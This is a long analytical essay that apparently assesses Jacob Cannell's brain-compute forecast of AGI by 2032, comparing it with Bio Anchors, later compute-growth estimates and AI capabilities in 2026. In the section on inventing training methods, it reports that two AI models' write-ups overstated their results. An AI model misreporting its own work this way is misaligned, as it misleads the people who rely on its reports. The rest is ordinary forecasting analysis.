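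As long as computation keeps growing fourfold a year, large disagreements about neurons change the forecast date fairly little. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 1.7 years. If VPT is only as good as a cat, and AI therefore needs 25 times as much computation as a brain, the delay is 2.3 years. Even if each neuron is equivalent to a seven-layer network, which would raise the human total to 2 × 10^30, the delay is about nine years.

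### What a brain-sized training run costs

Cannell argued that the hardware was already nearly affordable. Nvidia was about to release its Hopper chips, which he credited with 3.6 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At that rate, one chip running at full speed would need 2.8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 90 years, to perform 10^25 operations. He claimed it would take less than 1,000 chip-years, a limit about eleven times higher.

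A real training run would use up much of that margin. The chip's top speed assumes 8-bit numbers, and training that needs 16 bits would take twice as long. Chips also spend time waiting for data. If they run at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, the total is about 440 chip-years, still less than half of Cannell's limit. He estimated that a chip costs somewhat over $10,000 a year to use, so 1,000 chip-years would cost over $10 million. His own total was a few tens of millions.

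That price covers a single run by people who already know what to build. Cannell thought researchers find good algorithms by testing ideas at full scale, so the cost of the search matters more. A hundred full-scale attempts would cost a few billion dollars, which several companies could afford.

### From a crossing date to 75%

Cannell treated each large training project as a separate attempt at AGI, whose chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as its compute passes the human figure. The curve levels off above the band, where too little compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. Most projects would still fail because they had the wrong design or training data, or were not meant to produce a general system.

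He didn't publish the curve or say how many projects he expected, so nobody can recalculate the 75%. But if each project above the band has an independent 5% chance of success, 27 projects give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. At 1% each, it takes 138 projects.

The attempts are not independent, though. If every project uses the same kind of network, and that kind lacks something essential, they will all fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that deep learning lacks something essential and that nobody finds it by 2032. Then the probability of AGI by that date cannot exceed 70%, however many companies try. Someone who takes Steven Byrnes's view of the cortex seriously should therefore give a probability well below Cannell's 75%, even if they accept all of Cannell's figures for computation.

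Cannell described the 75% as a rough guess at what a more detailed model would produce, lowered to allow for a breakdown in Moore's law, the possibility that the human brain is exceptional, and incentives that favour narrow AI. Even the lowered figure requires high confidence on each point. If the forecast requires that none of these three threats stops progress and that somebody finds the algorithms in time, and the four conditions are independent and equally likely, each must be about 93% likely to give 75% overall. One reader liked that the date didn't follow mechanically from the model, and thought Bio Anchors gave a false impression of precision by comparison.

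### What could break the trend

Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips holding more transistors at a lower cost per transistor. Cannell knew that such trends can stop suddenly. The clock rate, the number of steps a chip takes per second, rose steadily until about 2006 and then levelled off when chips reached physical limits.

He did not worry about the end of Moore's law, because he took it as a sign that machines were about to match brains. He had argued in his earlier essay *Brain Efficiency* that brains are already close to the physical limits on computing. If chips stop improving because they are approaching the same limits, they must also be approaching the brain.

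Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who debated the post with Cannell, doubted that this argument would persuade anyone. He thought people who expect AGI to take a long time mostly believe the brain has better algorithms, not more efficient hardware. Cannell replied that quite a few people believe the brain has vastly more computing power than current chips. The argument counters that belief but doesn't settle whether the brain has better algorithms.

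A chip doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to be useful. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that $2,000 a year for the electricity to run an AGI would be trivial compared with the value of its work.

Cannell's second reason was that training runs in 2022 used older chips than the best ones about to go on sale, so typical training compute could rise tenfold just from companies buying the new ones. He thought only a major disaster, such as one that cut off chip production in Taiwan, could prevent that.

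Recent growth in computing power has come more from adding chips than from improving them. According to the research group Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 20% more powerful. Companies can keep adding chips for a while even if Moore's law ends, but they need ever more money, factories and electricity.

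John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff Speeds Update*, estimated that energy could become a serious constraint at about 10^29 operations per training run, a shortage of data at about 10^30, and delays in moving information within data centres at about 10^31. Money may run short first, because if spending keeps growing at its recent pace, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres soon after 2030.

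These limits don't affect a forecast that puts the requirement at 10^25 operations, or even 10^28. They matter a great deal if the requirement is 10^30 or more, because then a forecaster can't just add nine years to the date by assuming the old rate of growth continues.

The forecast could also fail if companies prefer narrow AI. One reader expected them to choose small, specialised models because these are cheaper to run and good data is scarce. Cannell argues that the economics favour general AI. He estimates that an AI able to replace half the American workforce would have a market worth a few trillion dollars a year in the United States alone. Companies could meet part of that demand with many specialised systems, but a system that can learn any job saves them from building a new one for each.

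People might also decide not to build AGI. Cannell argues that it would eventually become too cheap and easy to hold back. That is a reasonable answer if a few companies voluntarily choose not to build it, but a weaker one if governments act together while brain-sized training still needs large data centres that they can find and inspect. A five-year delay would make a forecast for 2032 wrong. Crox also acknowledged that regulation could slow or stop the developments he described.

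### Checking the date against economic growth

As an outside check, Cannell used a model by David Roodman, who fitted a curve to the size of the world economy over all of human history. Growth has sped up over the long run, and the best-fitting curve keeps accelerating until it becomes infinite in about 2047. On the model's typical path, the economy grows from $80 trillion in 2022 to about $1,000 trillion in 2037. That is 18% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%.

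Cannell asked whether AGI in about 2028 could produce growth like that:

1. If AGI does the work of half the American workforce, that is about 60 million workers.
2. If each needs one high-end chip, and chips last about two years, Nvidia must sell 30 million a year.
3. That would bring in $300 billion a year, 30 times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2022. At the 80% annual growth of the time, Nvidia would get there in about 2028.
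4. The chips would use about 60 gigawatts of power, which he thought might double the consumption of American data centres.

These numbers are all possible, so an economy transformed by AGI around 2030 would not need an absurd number of chips. But 60 million American workers produce only about an eighth of the world's output, so adding another 60 million would raise it by about 12% once. On Roodman's curve, output grows by more than that every year.

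The check also does little to support 2028 in particular. Roodman's curve contains no information about AI or brains, and AGI in 2033 could fit it about as well if growth were a little faster afterwards. Cannell called the match between Nvidia's revenue and his date a coincidence.

### Why Bio Anchors reached a later date

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report started from much the same assumptions about the brain as Cannell's forecast and put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a 2023 survey in which respondents relied on Bio Anchors for their timelines more often than on any other source, apart from their own judgement.

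Like Cannell, Cotra estimated a requirement and worked out when AI developers would meet it. She projected growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method lets a company get the same result with half the operations, its effective compute doubles without new chips.

The main difference was in the requirement. Cotra gave little weight to the lifetime anchor, the one of her six estimates that is close to Cannell's. Her main estimates began with the rate at which a brain computes, and asked how much training an artificial network of that size would need:

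training compute = operations per second × horizon length × number of examples

The horizon length is how many seconds of experience the learner needs before it gets useful feedback. Someone guessing the next word gets it almost at once, while someone running a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, which put the compute requirement at roughly 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP.

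Even the lowest of these assumes that networks learn far less efficiently than people. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain in his report for Open Philanthropy, 10^30 operations would take 10^15 seconds, or about 30 million years of experience, compared with 30 years for Cannell's human learner. Cotra based her larger number on research into how much data networks need as they grow, while Cannell assumed that a good enough design could learn about as efficiently as a brain.

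The table gives the time needed to grow from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020 to each requirement, at two constant growth rates. The slower rate is roughly what Cotra expected for effective compute, and the faster one is a later estimate of actual growth.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Cannell's human lifetime | 3 | 1.5 |
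| 10^30 | Bio Anchors, short horizon | 12 | 6 |
| 10^33 | Bio Anchors, medium horizon | 17 | 9 |
| 10^36 | Bio Anchors, long horizon | 23 | 12 |
| 10^41 | Bio Anchors, all of evolution | 31 | 17 |

Cotra's median was near the late end of the slower column because she gave weight to the higher requirements and companies cannot keep raising their spending that fast for decades. At the faster rate, her three main requirements give dates from 2026 to 2032, the same range as Cannell's human band. So if AGI arrives by 2032, the date alone won't show which of them was right about how much computation it takes.

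The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived since neurons evolved. More than 90% of it comes from tiny worms called nematodes. Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's estimate of 10^41 by estimating how much sunlight the Earth had received and how much computation living things could have done with that energy. They got upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, a little below Cotra's figure. Using these limits instead would bring the forecast date forward by about a year at most.

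### The dispute over horizon length

Cannell objected that horizon length was an invention of the report. He thought that if it greatly affected how much training networks need, researchers who study scaling would already have found and written about it. He saw two possible meanings for the term. One was the rarity of rewards in some kinds of training, but brains and advanced networks avoid that problem by also learning to predict what they see and hear, which gives them constant feedback. The other was learning how to learn, but developers would use that only if it sped up their progress.

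He also argued that Bio Anchors failed to explain the past. He said that its method, applied to animals and brain modules, would predict that AI in 2022 was nowhere near matching primate vision.

Kokotajlo had his own doubts about horizon length, but he didn't accept that its absence from machine-learning papers counted against it. He also questioned whether AI in 2022 was really as impressive as a bee or a raven. If it wasn't, Bio Anchors hadn't been wrong about them. He thought vision was a much better example and urged Cannell to work out the numbers, because they could be strong evidence for earlier dates.

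Cannell's figures allow a rough calculation. Recognising a picture takes less than a second, so the short-horizon requirement applies, which is 10^30 for a whole human brain. If the computation per example and the number of examples both grow in proportion to the size of the network, the requirement grows with the square of that size. An owl monkey's visual cortex has about a thousandth of the human brain's capacity, so its requirement is a million times smaller, or 10^24. CLIP used 10^21, a thousand times less.

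If CLIP does only a tenth of what that cortex does, the requirement falls to 10^22, and most of the conflict disappears. But networks like CLIP name objects in clear photographs about as well as people do. If this task takes a tenth of the human visual cortex, or a hundredth of the brain, the requirement is 10^26, which is 100,000 times what CLIP used. Even if it takes only 0.3% of the visual cortex, the method's estimate is about 100 times too high.

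So Cannell was probably right that Bio Anchors overestimates the training needed to recognise objects. The calculation already uses the shortest horizon, so the error must be in the number of examples. We can't tell from success in vision whether an AI needs far more training to run a company than to recognise a dog.

Later progress on long tasks is better evidence about that. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) noted that AI systems could already do many tasks that take people hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. The length of a task isn't the same as horizon length, because a model can learn to do long tasks from training that gives it frequent feedback. Developers seem to have done something like this with the first models they trained to reason at length. Those models learned most of what they knew by predicting text, and the reasoning training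 that followed used only a small share of their training compute. This favours Cannell's view, at least for tasks of up to a day.

### Where Bio Anchors went wrong

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Shor's comparison with honeybees had suggested 2045. By 2026, many forecasters thought even those dates were too late. Alexander tried to find which numbers in Cotra's report had caused the error.

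He concluded that Cotra had been about right on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. They improved by about 200%, so each year's methods needed only a third of the previous year's computation. Since training compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth Cotra had expected.

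Suppose AGI needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as the best current system. The number of years to close that gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the annual growth. That gives nine years (5 / 0.556) at 3.6-fold growth and just under five years (5 / 1.029) at 10.7-fold growth.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's performance. The most efficient needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

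She then lowered the rate because researchers had been working directly on image classification, with a clear score to improve, while nobody could yet do the same for transformative AI. She also thought AGI might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

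The effect of each correction on the same gap of 100,000 is easy to work out:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's estimate) | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 9.0 |
| 1.7-fold (the 2020 study, unadjusted) | 2.8-fold | 4.7-fold | 7.4 |
| 3-fold (the later estimate) | 2.8-fold | 8.3-fold | 5.4 |
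| 3-fold | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 4.9 |

Alexander says that correcting the figure for algorithms alone removes most of the error. Lowering the rate caused only part of this error, since the unadjusted result would also have been much too slow. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised her for using single values for such uncertain quantities, which made the whole forecast too confident. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

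Some readers suspected motivated reasoning. One suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had chosen a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another number to get a respectable date. Alexander doubted this because the study she used was nearly the only one available. The suspicion is hard to test, and it could apply to almost any forecast with several adjustable numbers, including Cannell's.

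### Crox's recalculation

Alexander's diagnosis relied on Crox, who had updated a model that Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy in 2023 as a successor to Bio Anchors. The model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Davidson estimated that a system able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them.

Davidson's model originally gave about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. Crox made two changes:

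1. He replaced the growth rate with newer estimates from Epoch AI. By his count, effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. (Alexander's figures differ somewhat.) This change alone moved the date to late 2034.
2. He lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their effective compute at 10^27. Davidson's model then gave the distance from there to full automation. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

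With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox also ran scenarios in which growth slows or current systems are less capable than he thought. These gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

Alexander wrote that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but this omits the second change, which made the requirement 5,000 times smaller. Better growth figures explain only about half of the shift. The rest depends on the 2.5% share, which Crox admitted was hard to base on evidence. If the true share were 1%, the requirement would be higher and the date later.

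The projected growth rate of effective compute has held up fairly well so far. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year check on an essay of the same name, reports that roughly tenfold annual growth was "roughly supported" by mid-2026, though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude off the trend. This rate may not last, since the AI Futures Project, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expects training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which delays its projected takeoff by up to about a year.

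Effective compute is also a questionable measure. Crox warned that better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier, and that they may help with some kinds of task much more than others. Cannell's formula avoids this problem by counting only actual operations, but this leaves him with no way to estimate how long the missing algorithms will take to develop.

A commenter on Alexander's post, David Schneider-Joseph, found another weakness, and Alexander repeated the criticism in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Much of her evidence compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. For instance, a dialysis machine uses about a thousand times as much energy as a kidney, while solar panels capture sunlight about ten times as efficiently as leaves.

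Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020. They would have produced nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms improved enormously in between. That makes them unusable as a baseline for measuring progress from a particular year. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this problem. An error of 2.5 orders of magnitude would move the date by about four and a half years at Cotra's rate of growth, or two and a half years at the faster rate.

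### Does the brain fix what AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method in 2021. He argued that the computation used by a brain or by evolution doesn't determine how much an AI needs, because engineers can use their understanding of a problem, while evolution works by trial and error. As Alexander recounts, Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could in 1920. That change didn't come from steady improvement in the efficiency of earlier machines.

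One reply on LessWrong was that deep learning isn't independent of the brain, since researchers have borrowed ideas from neuroscience. If engineers copy a design closely enough, the result should have similar needs. This is fair for networks that resemble the brain, but language models need thousands of times more text than a child does, so the copy is far from complete.

Cannell has a better defence against Yudkowsky's objection than Cotra did, because he compared many brains with many networks and so didn't have to assume a link between their computation and their abilities. Where the comparisons are good, they are evidence of what engineers needed. The objection still applies where they are poor, and especially to extrapolating from recognising pictures and producing language to everything else people can do.

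In 2026 Alexander argued that events had mostly gone against Yudkowsky. Progress had been smooth and measurable, and had come largely from bigger data centres and steadily better algorithms. He saw just one important change since 2020, the arrival around 2024 of models that use more computation when they answer a question, and he didn't think it was a new paradigm. He gave Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would work sooner than Cotra expected or people would find something better in the meantime. By 2026 the first seemed to be happening.

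A critic on LessWrong answered that the change in 2024 was exactly the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Each new GPT model had previously used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement had therefore come from something Cotra's model didn't measure. Another reader thought this exaggerated the change, because letting a model think for longer had given the field about two years of progress almost for free. But the cost of each answer, they said, rises so quickly that hiring a person soon becomes cheaper.

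The critic also attacked Alexander's defence of the anchors, which was that the very high and very low ones cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the result. The critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a chance of the Second Coming and an equal chance of help from aliens. The critic argued that the average might look sensible, but nobody should trust the economist who produced it.

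The two sides were partly judging different things. Alexander was right that the general method of projecting effective compute worked well with better numbers. But this does little to support estimates based on the brain, because the dates improved mainly when forecasters corrected the growth rate and, in Crox's case, replaced the brain-based requirement with a judgement about what AI could already do.

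Kokotajlo's group has taken the same approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's model estimates the effective compute needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2029 when the group graded its earlier predictions, though automating programming is a much narrower target than AGI.

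## Checking the forecast against the record

Cannell's deadline is at least five years away, and even then the outcome alone will be weak evidence about the quality of the forecast. Cannell gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the deadline, while one reader of the essay doubted that the chance within ten years was above 20%. AGI's arrival in time would favour Cannell's 75% over the reader's 20% by nearly 4 to 1, and its absence would favour the reader by about 3 to 1 (80 to 25). But Cannell also predicted when training compute would reach the human figure and what should follow, and there is already a good deal of evidence on both.

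### Training compute since 2022

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on the chips OpenAI used and the length of the training run. Cannell's graph showed the first large projects reaching the human band in 2026, so the hardware came about three years early. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 operations.

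xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model whose training run Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. GPT-6 Astra seems to be larger still. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, first published in The New York Times, puts it at nearly 10^27. Most AI companies keep these numbers secret, so outsiders have to estimate them.

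The table converts the runs into human lifetimes of computation, using both ends of Carlsmith's range, his best guess and Cannell's figure:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes at 10^22 (low) | At 10^24 (Carlsmith's best guess) | At 10^25 (Cannell) | At 10^26 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 260 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
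| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,100 | 21 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 10^27 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

So if Carlsmith's range is right, the largest AI systems have now had at least as much computation as a person has in a lifetime. They have had less only on the estimate that treats every neuron as a seven-layer network. That estimate puts a human lifetime at 2 × 10^30 operations, 2,000 times as many as GPT-6 Astra has had.

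Some of the best models used much less training compute than Astra. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Claude Fable 5.0 was an exception and may have used about 3 × 10^26. Anthropic's leading models have thus used between a few and a few dozen of Cannell's lifetimes of compute.

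According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest runs may now be growing more slowly. OpenAI's training compute rose about 48-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or threefold a year. Astra used only about twice as much training compute as Grok 4, which came out more than a year earlier.

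There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Part of the past growth came from training runs lengthening 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. It expects training runs to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, so fivefold growth can continue only if single runs use an ever larger share of the chips.

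A slowdown matters only if the true requirement is far above 10^25. Getting from 10^27 to 10^30 takes a little over four years at fivefold annual growth and seven and a half years at 2.5-fold. Only the faster rate reaches 10^30 before Cannell's deadline.

Cannell was right that brain-sized training runs were close, and they arrived even sooner than he expected. But he also thought AGI was most likely to arrive while large projects were crossing the human band. If the band covers one order of magnitude centred on 10^25, it ends at about 3 × 10^25. Large projects began crossing it in 2023, and by the end of 2026 they have probably finished or are about to. If Cannell had known how fast training compute would grow, his method would have given a date several years before 2032. His published date now leaves years for finding algorithms, though his method did not set aside time for that.

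### What AI could do by the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

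AI has improved almost as strikingly at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often reviewers judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported on 9 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were at about 21%.

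Models have done much worse at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars' worth of computation for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had information about the human method.

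These results fall short of most definitions of AGI, by very different margins:

- **Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter).** The best model still fails on 59% of the freelance projects, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely. Another year of similar progress could change the first part of this verdict.
- **Matching the best experts at virtually every cognitive task.** Current AI clearly fails. It may be as good as the best experts in parts of mathematics, but Epoch AI's test suggests that it is well behind them at devising new training methods.
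- **Matching a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities.** GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for long-term memory storage. Proving theorems does nothing for that zero, so a newer model qualifies only if it can also go on learning from experience.
- **Beating the median adult in each of ten faculties, as Burnell and colleagues propose.** GPT-6 Astra would probably fail on perception, because it answered only 27.5% of counting questions that people find easy.

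AI has not yet come close to replacing half the workforce, which Cannell expected AGI to do within a few years. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, judged from benchmarks that the model had strengths but kept many of the usual weaknesses, despite claims that it was AGI. Its result of 21% on freelance projects supports that judgment.

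AI's abilities are too uneven for a single number such as P to describe well. Very few people could have contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while almost anyone can count eggs in a photograph.

### Does passing the human figure without AGI refute the argument?

Soon after Cannell published the forecast, a reader pointed to PaLM, a language model that Google had announced in April 2022. PaLM had used 2.6 × 10^24 operations and seemed to the reader far below human level. By Cannell's figures, this was consistent with the forecast, because PaLM had used a quarter of a person's lifetime compute and 2.6 times that of the brain's language areas. He replied that PaLM was perhaps comparable to the language areas and predicted that it would beat typical people at some language tasks. By Carlsmith's best guess, though, PaLM had already used more than two human lifetimes' worth of compute.

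The objection now holds whichever estimate one prefers. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times Cannell's human figure. Epoch AI is fairly confident in that number because it follows from the size of the network and the amount of training data. Nobody considers Llama 3.1 to be AGI. Anyone who believed that 10^25 operations were *enough* for AGI was wrong by 2023.

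Cannell told the same reader that each such model had only a small chance of being AGI, because it also needed a sufficiently general design, training environment and objective. It would therefore take a long series of failures to refute him, and he would have to say how small the chance is.

The next table shows the probability that every model fails, for three values of that chance. The first column uses the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025. The second uses its projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030.

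| Chance that each model is AGI | All of 33 models fail | All of 200 models fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 72% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 82% |

The failures up to mid-2025 favour a 1% chance of AGI per model over a 5% chance by about four to one. If another 200 models fail by 2030, 5% will be ruled out and 1% will look doubtful. Lowering the chance to 0.1% would explain the failures, but 200 models would then have had only an 18% chance of producing AGI between them, far below 75%. Cannell's answer becomes untestable if its defenders lower the chance per model after every failure but keep the 75%.

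Because most of these models have similar networks and were trained on similar text, the 33 failures may amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence. It is also unclear which models to count. Epoch AI's list includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which were not built for general cognitive work.

The requirement for a general design creates a similar problem, because when a model falls short, a defender can always name something it lacked. Cannell partly avoided this in 2023 by listing features that GPT-4 lacked, but GPT-4 had already passed his human figure by then. A test would need such a list in advance, along with a deadline. For example, he could predict that a model with those features, continual learning and 10^26 operations of training on text, video and action will match a typical adult in every faculty on Burnell and colleagues' list. If somebody built that model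 and it failed, he would have to give up the human figure.

A tougher test of the claim that capability follows P is already possible. By Cannell's figures, a person has 500 times as much lifetime compute as a raven, and GPT-6 Astra has had 100 times as much as a person. If brains and networks belonged on one scale, Astra's lead over people should be about three quarters as large as people's lead over ravens, measured in orders of magnitude. Its record on freelance work and counting doesn't fit that prediction at all. Networks must get much less *general* ability from each operation than brains do.

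The brain is still of some use as a guide. Some of Cannell's comparisons already allowed for a large difference in efficiency. If CLIP's training compute matched only the part of a monkey's visual cortex that recognises objects, AGI would need between 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 operations, and the largest runs are now within that range. A weaker version of the argument can still be defended, in which lifetime compute gives the rough scale of the problem and networks need perhaps a hundred or a thousand times more. But this version lacks most of the precision that made 10^25 attractive.

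### Reasoning models and algorithms

Much of the recent progress has come from changes that P measures badly or not at all. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

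Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data that help to separate the effects of the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its remaining error is called the pretraining loss. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The Japanese site oaoage gives some of the numbers in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on a capability index:

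| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining and gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in its loss, and o3 gained 22 with almost none. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

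P includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, since that is part of a model's training. But reinforcement learning used only a small share of the training compute in the first reasoning models, so P barely rose while capability rose a great deal. P also leaves out the extra compute that a reasoning model uses when it answers. A theory in which capability depends mainly on training compute would not have predicted gains this large.

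Cannell could fairly reply that brains also compute while they think. By his figures, an hour of human thought takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. Nesov guesses that some recent Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters per token, which implies roughly 10^12 operations. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning then uses about as much computation as a brain does in nine seconds. By this measure, early language models had only a tiny fraction of a second of brain time to answer hard questions, so it isn't surprising that they did better with more. But the formula P = C × T doesn't include this second comparison with the brain.

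Other evidence suggests that algorithms have mattered more than the size of training runs. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms, and says frontier capabilities track training compute less closely than outsiders expect.

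These facts count against P as a measure of capability, but they fit Cannell's account of how AGI would come about fairly well. He expected hardware to match the brain first and software to catch up a little later, because researchers with plenty of chips could test more ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic data and similar work, which is close to the search for algorithms that Cannell described. The sequence also fits, since GPT-4 passed the human figure in 2023 and reasoning models arrived the next year.

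Reasoning models partly have one feature on Cannell's 2023 list, the ability of a model to feed its internal activity back into itself. They feed back their written reasoning, which carries much less information than that activity.

However, any theory in which more hardware leads to better algorithms would have predicted the same sequence without using the figure for humans. To credit the brain comparison, we would need evidence that the new methods worked because models had reached about 10^25 operations, and would have failed with a hundredth of that.

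### Forecasts by other methods

Most forecasters now rely on what AI systems have done rather than on comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, made this choice because it thinks benchmark trends have become better evidence about how much effective compute AGI needs. The group's model extends the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete until AI could replace a company's programmers, then estimates how much this would speed up further research.

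The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding at about 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in its earlier model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the length of tasks was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

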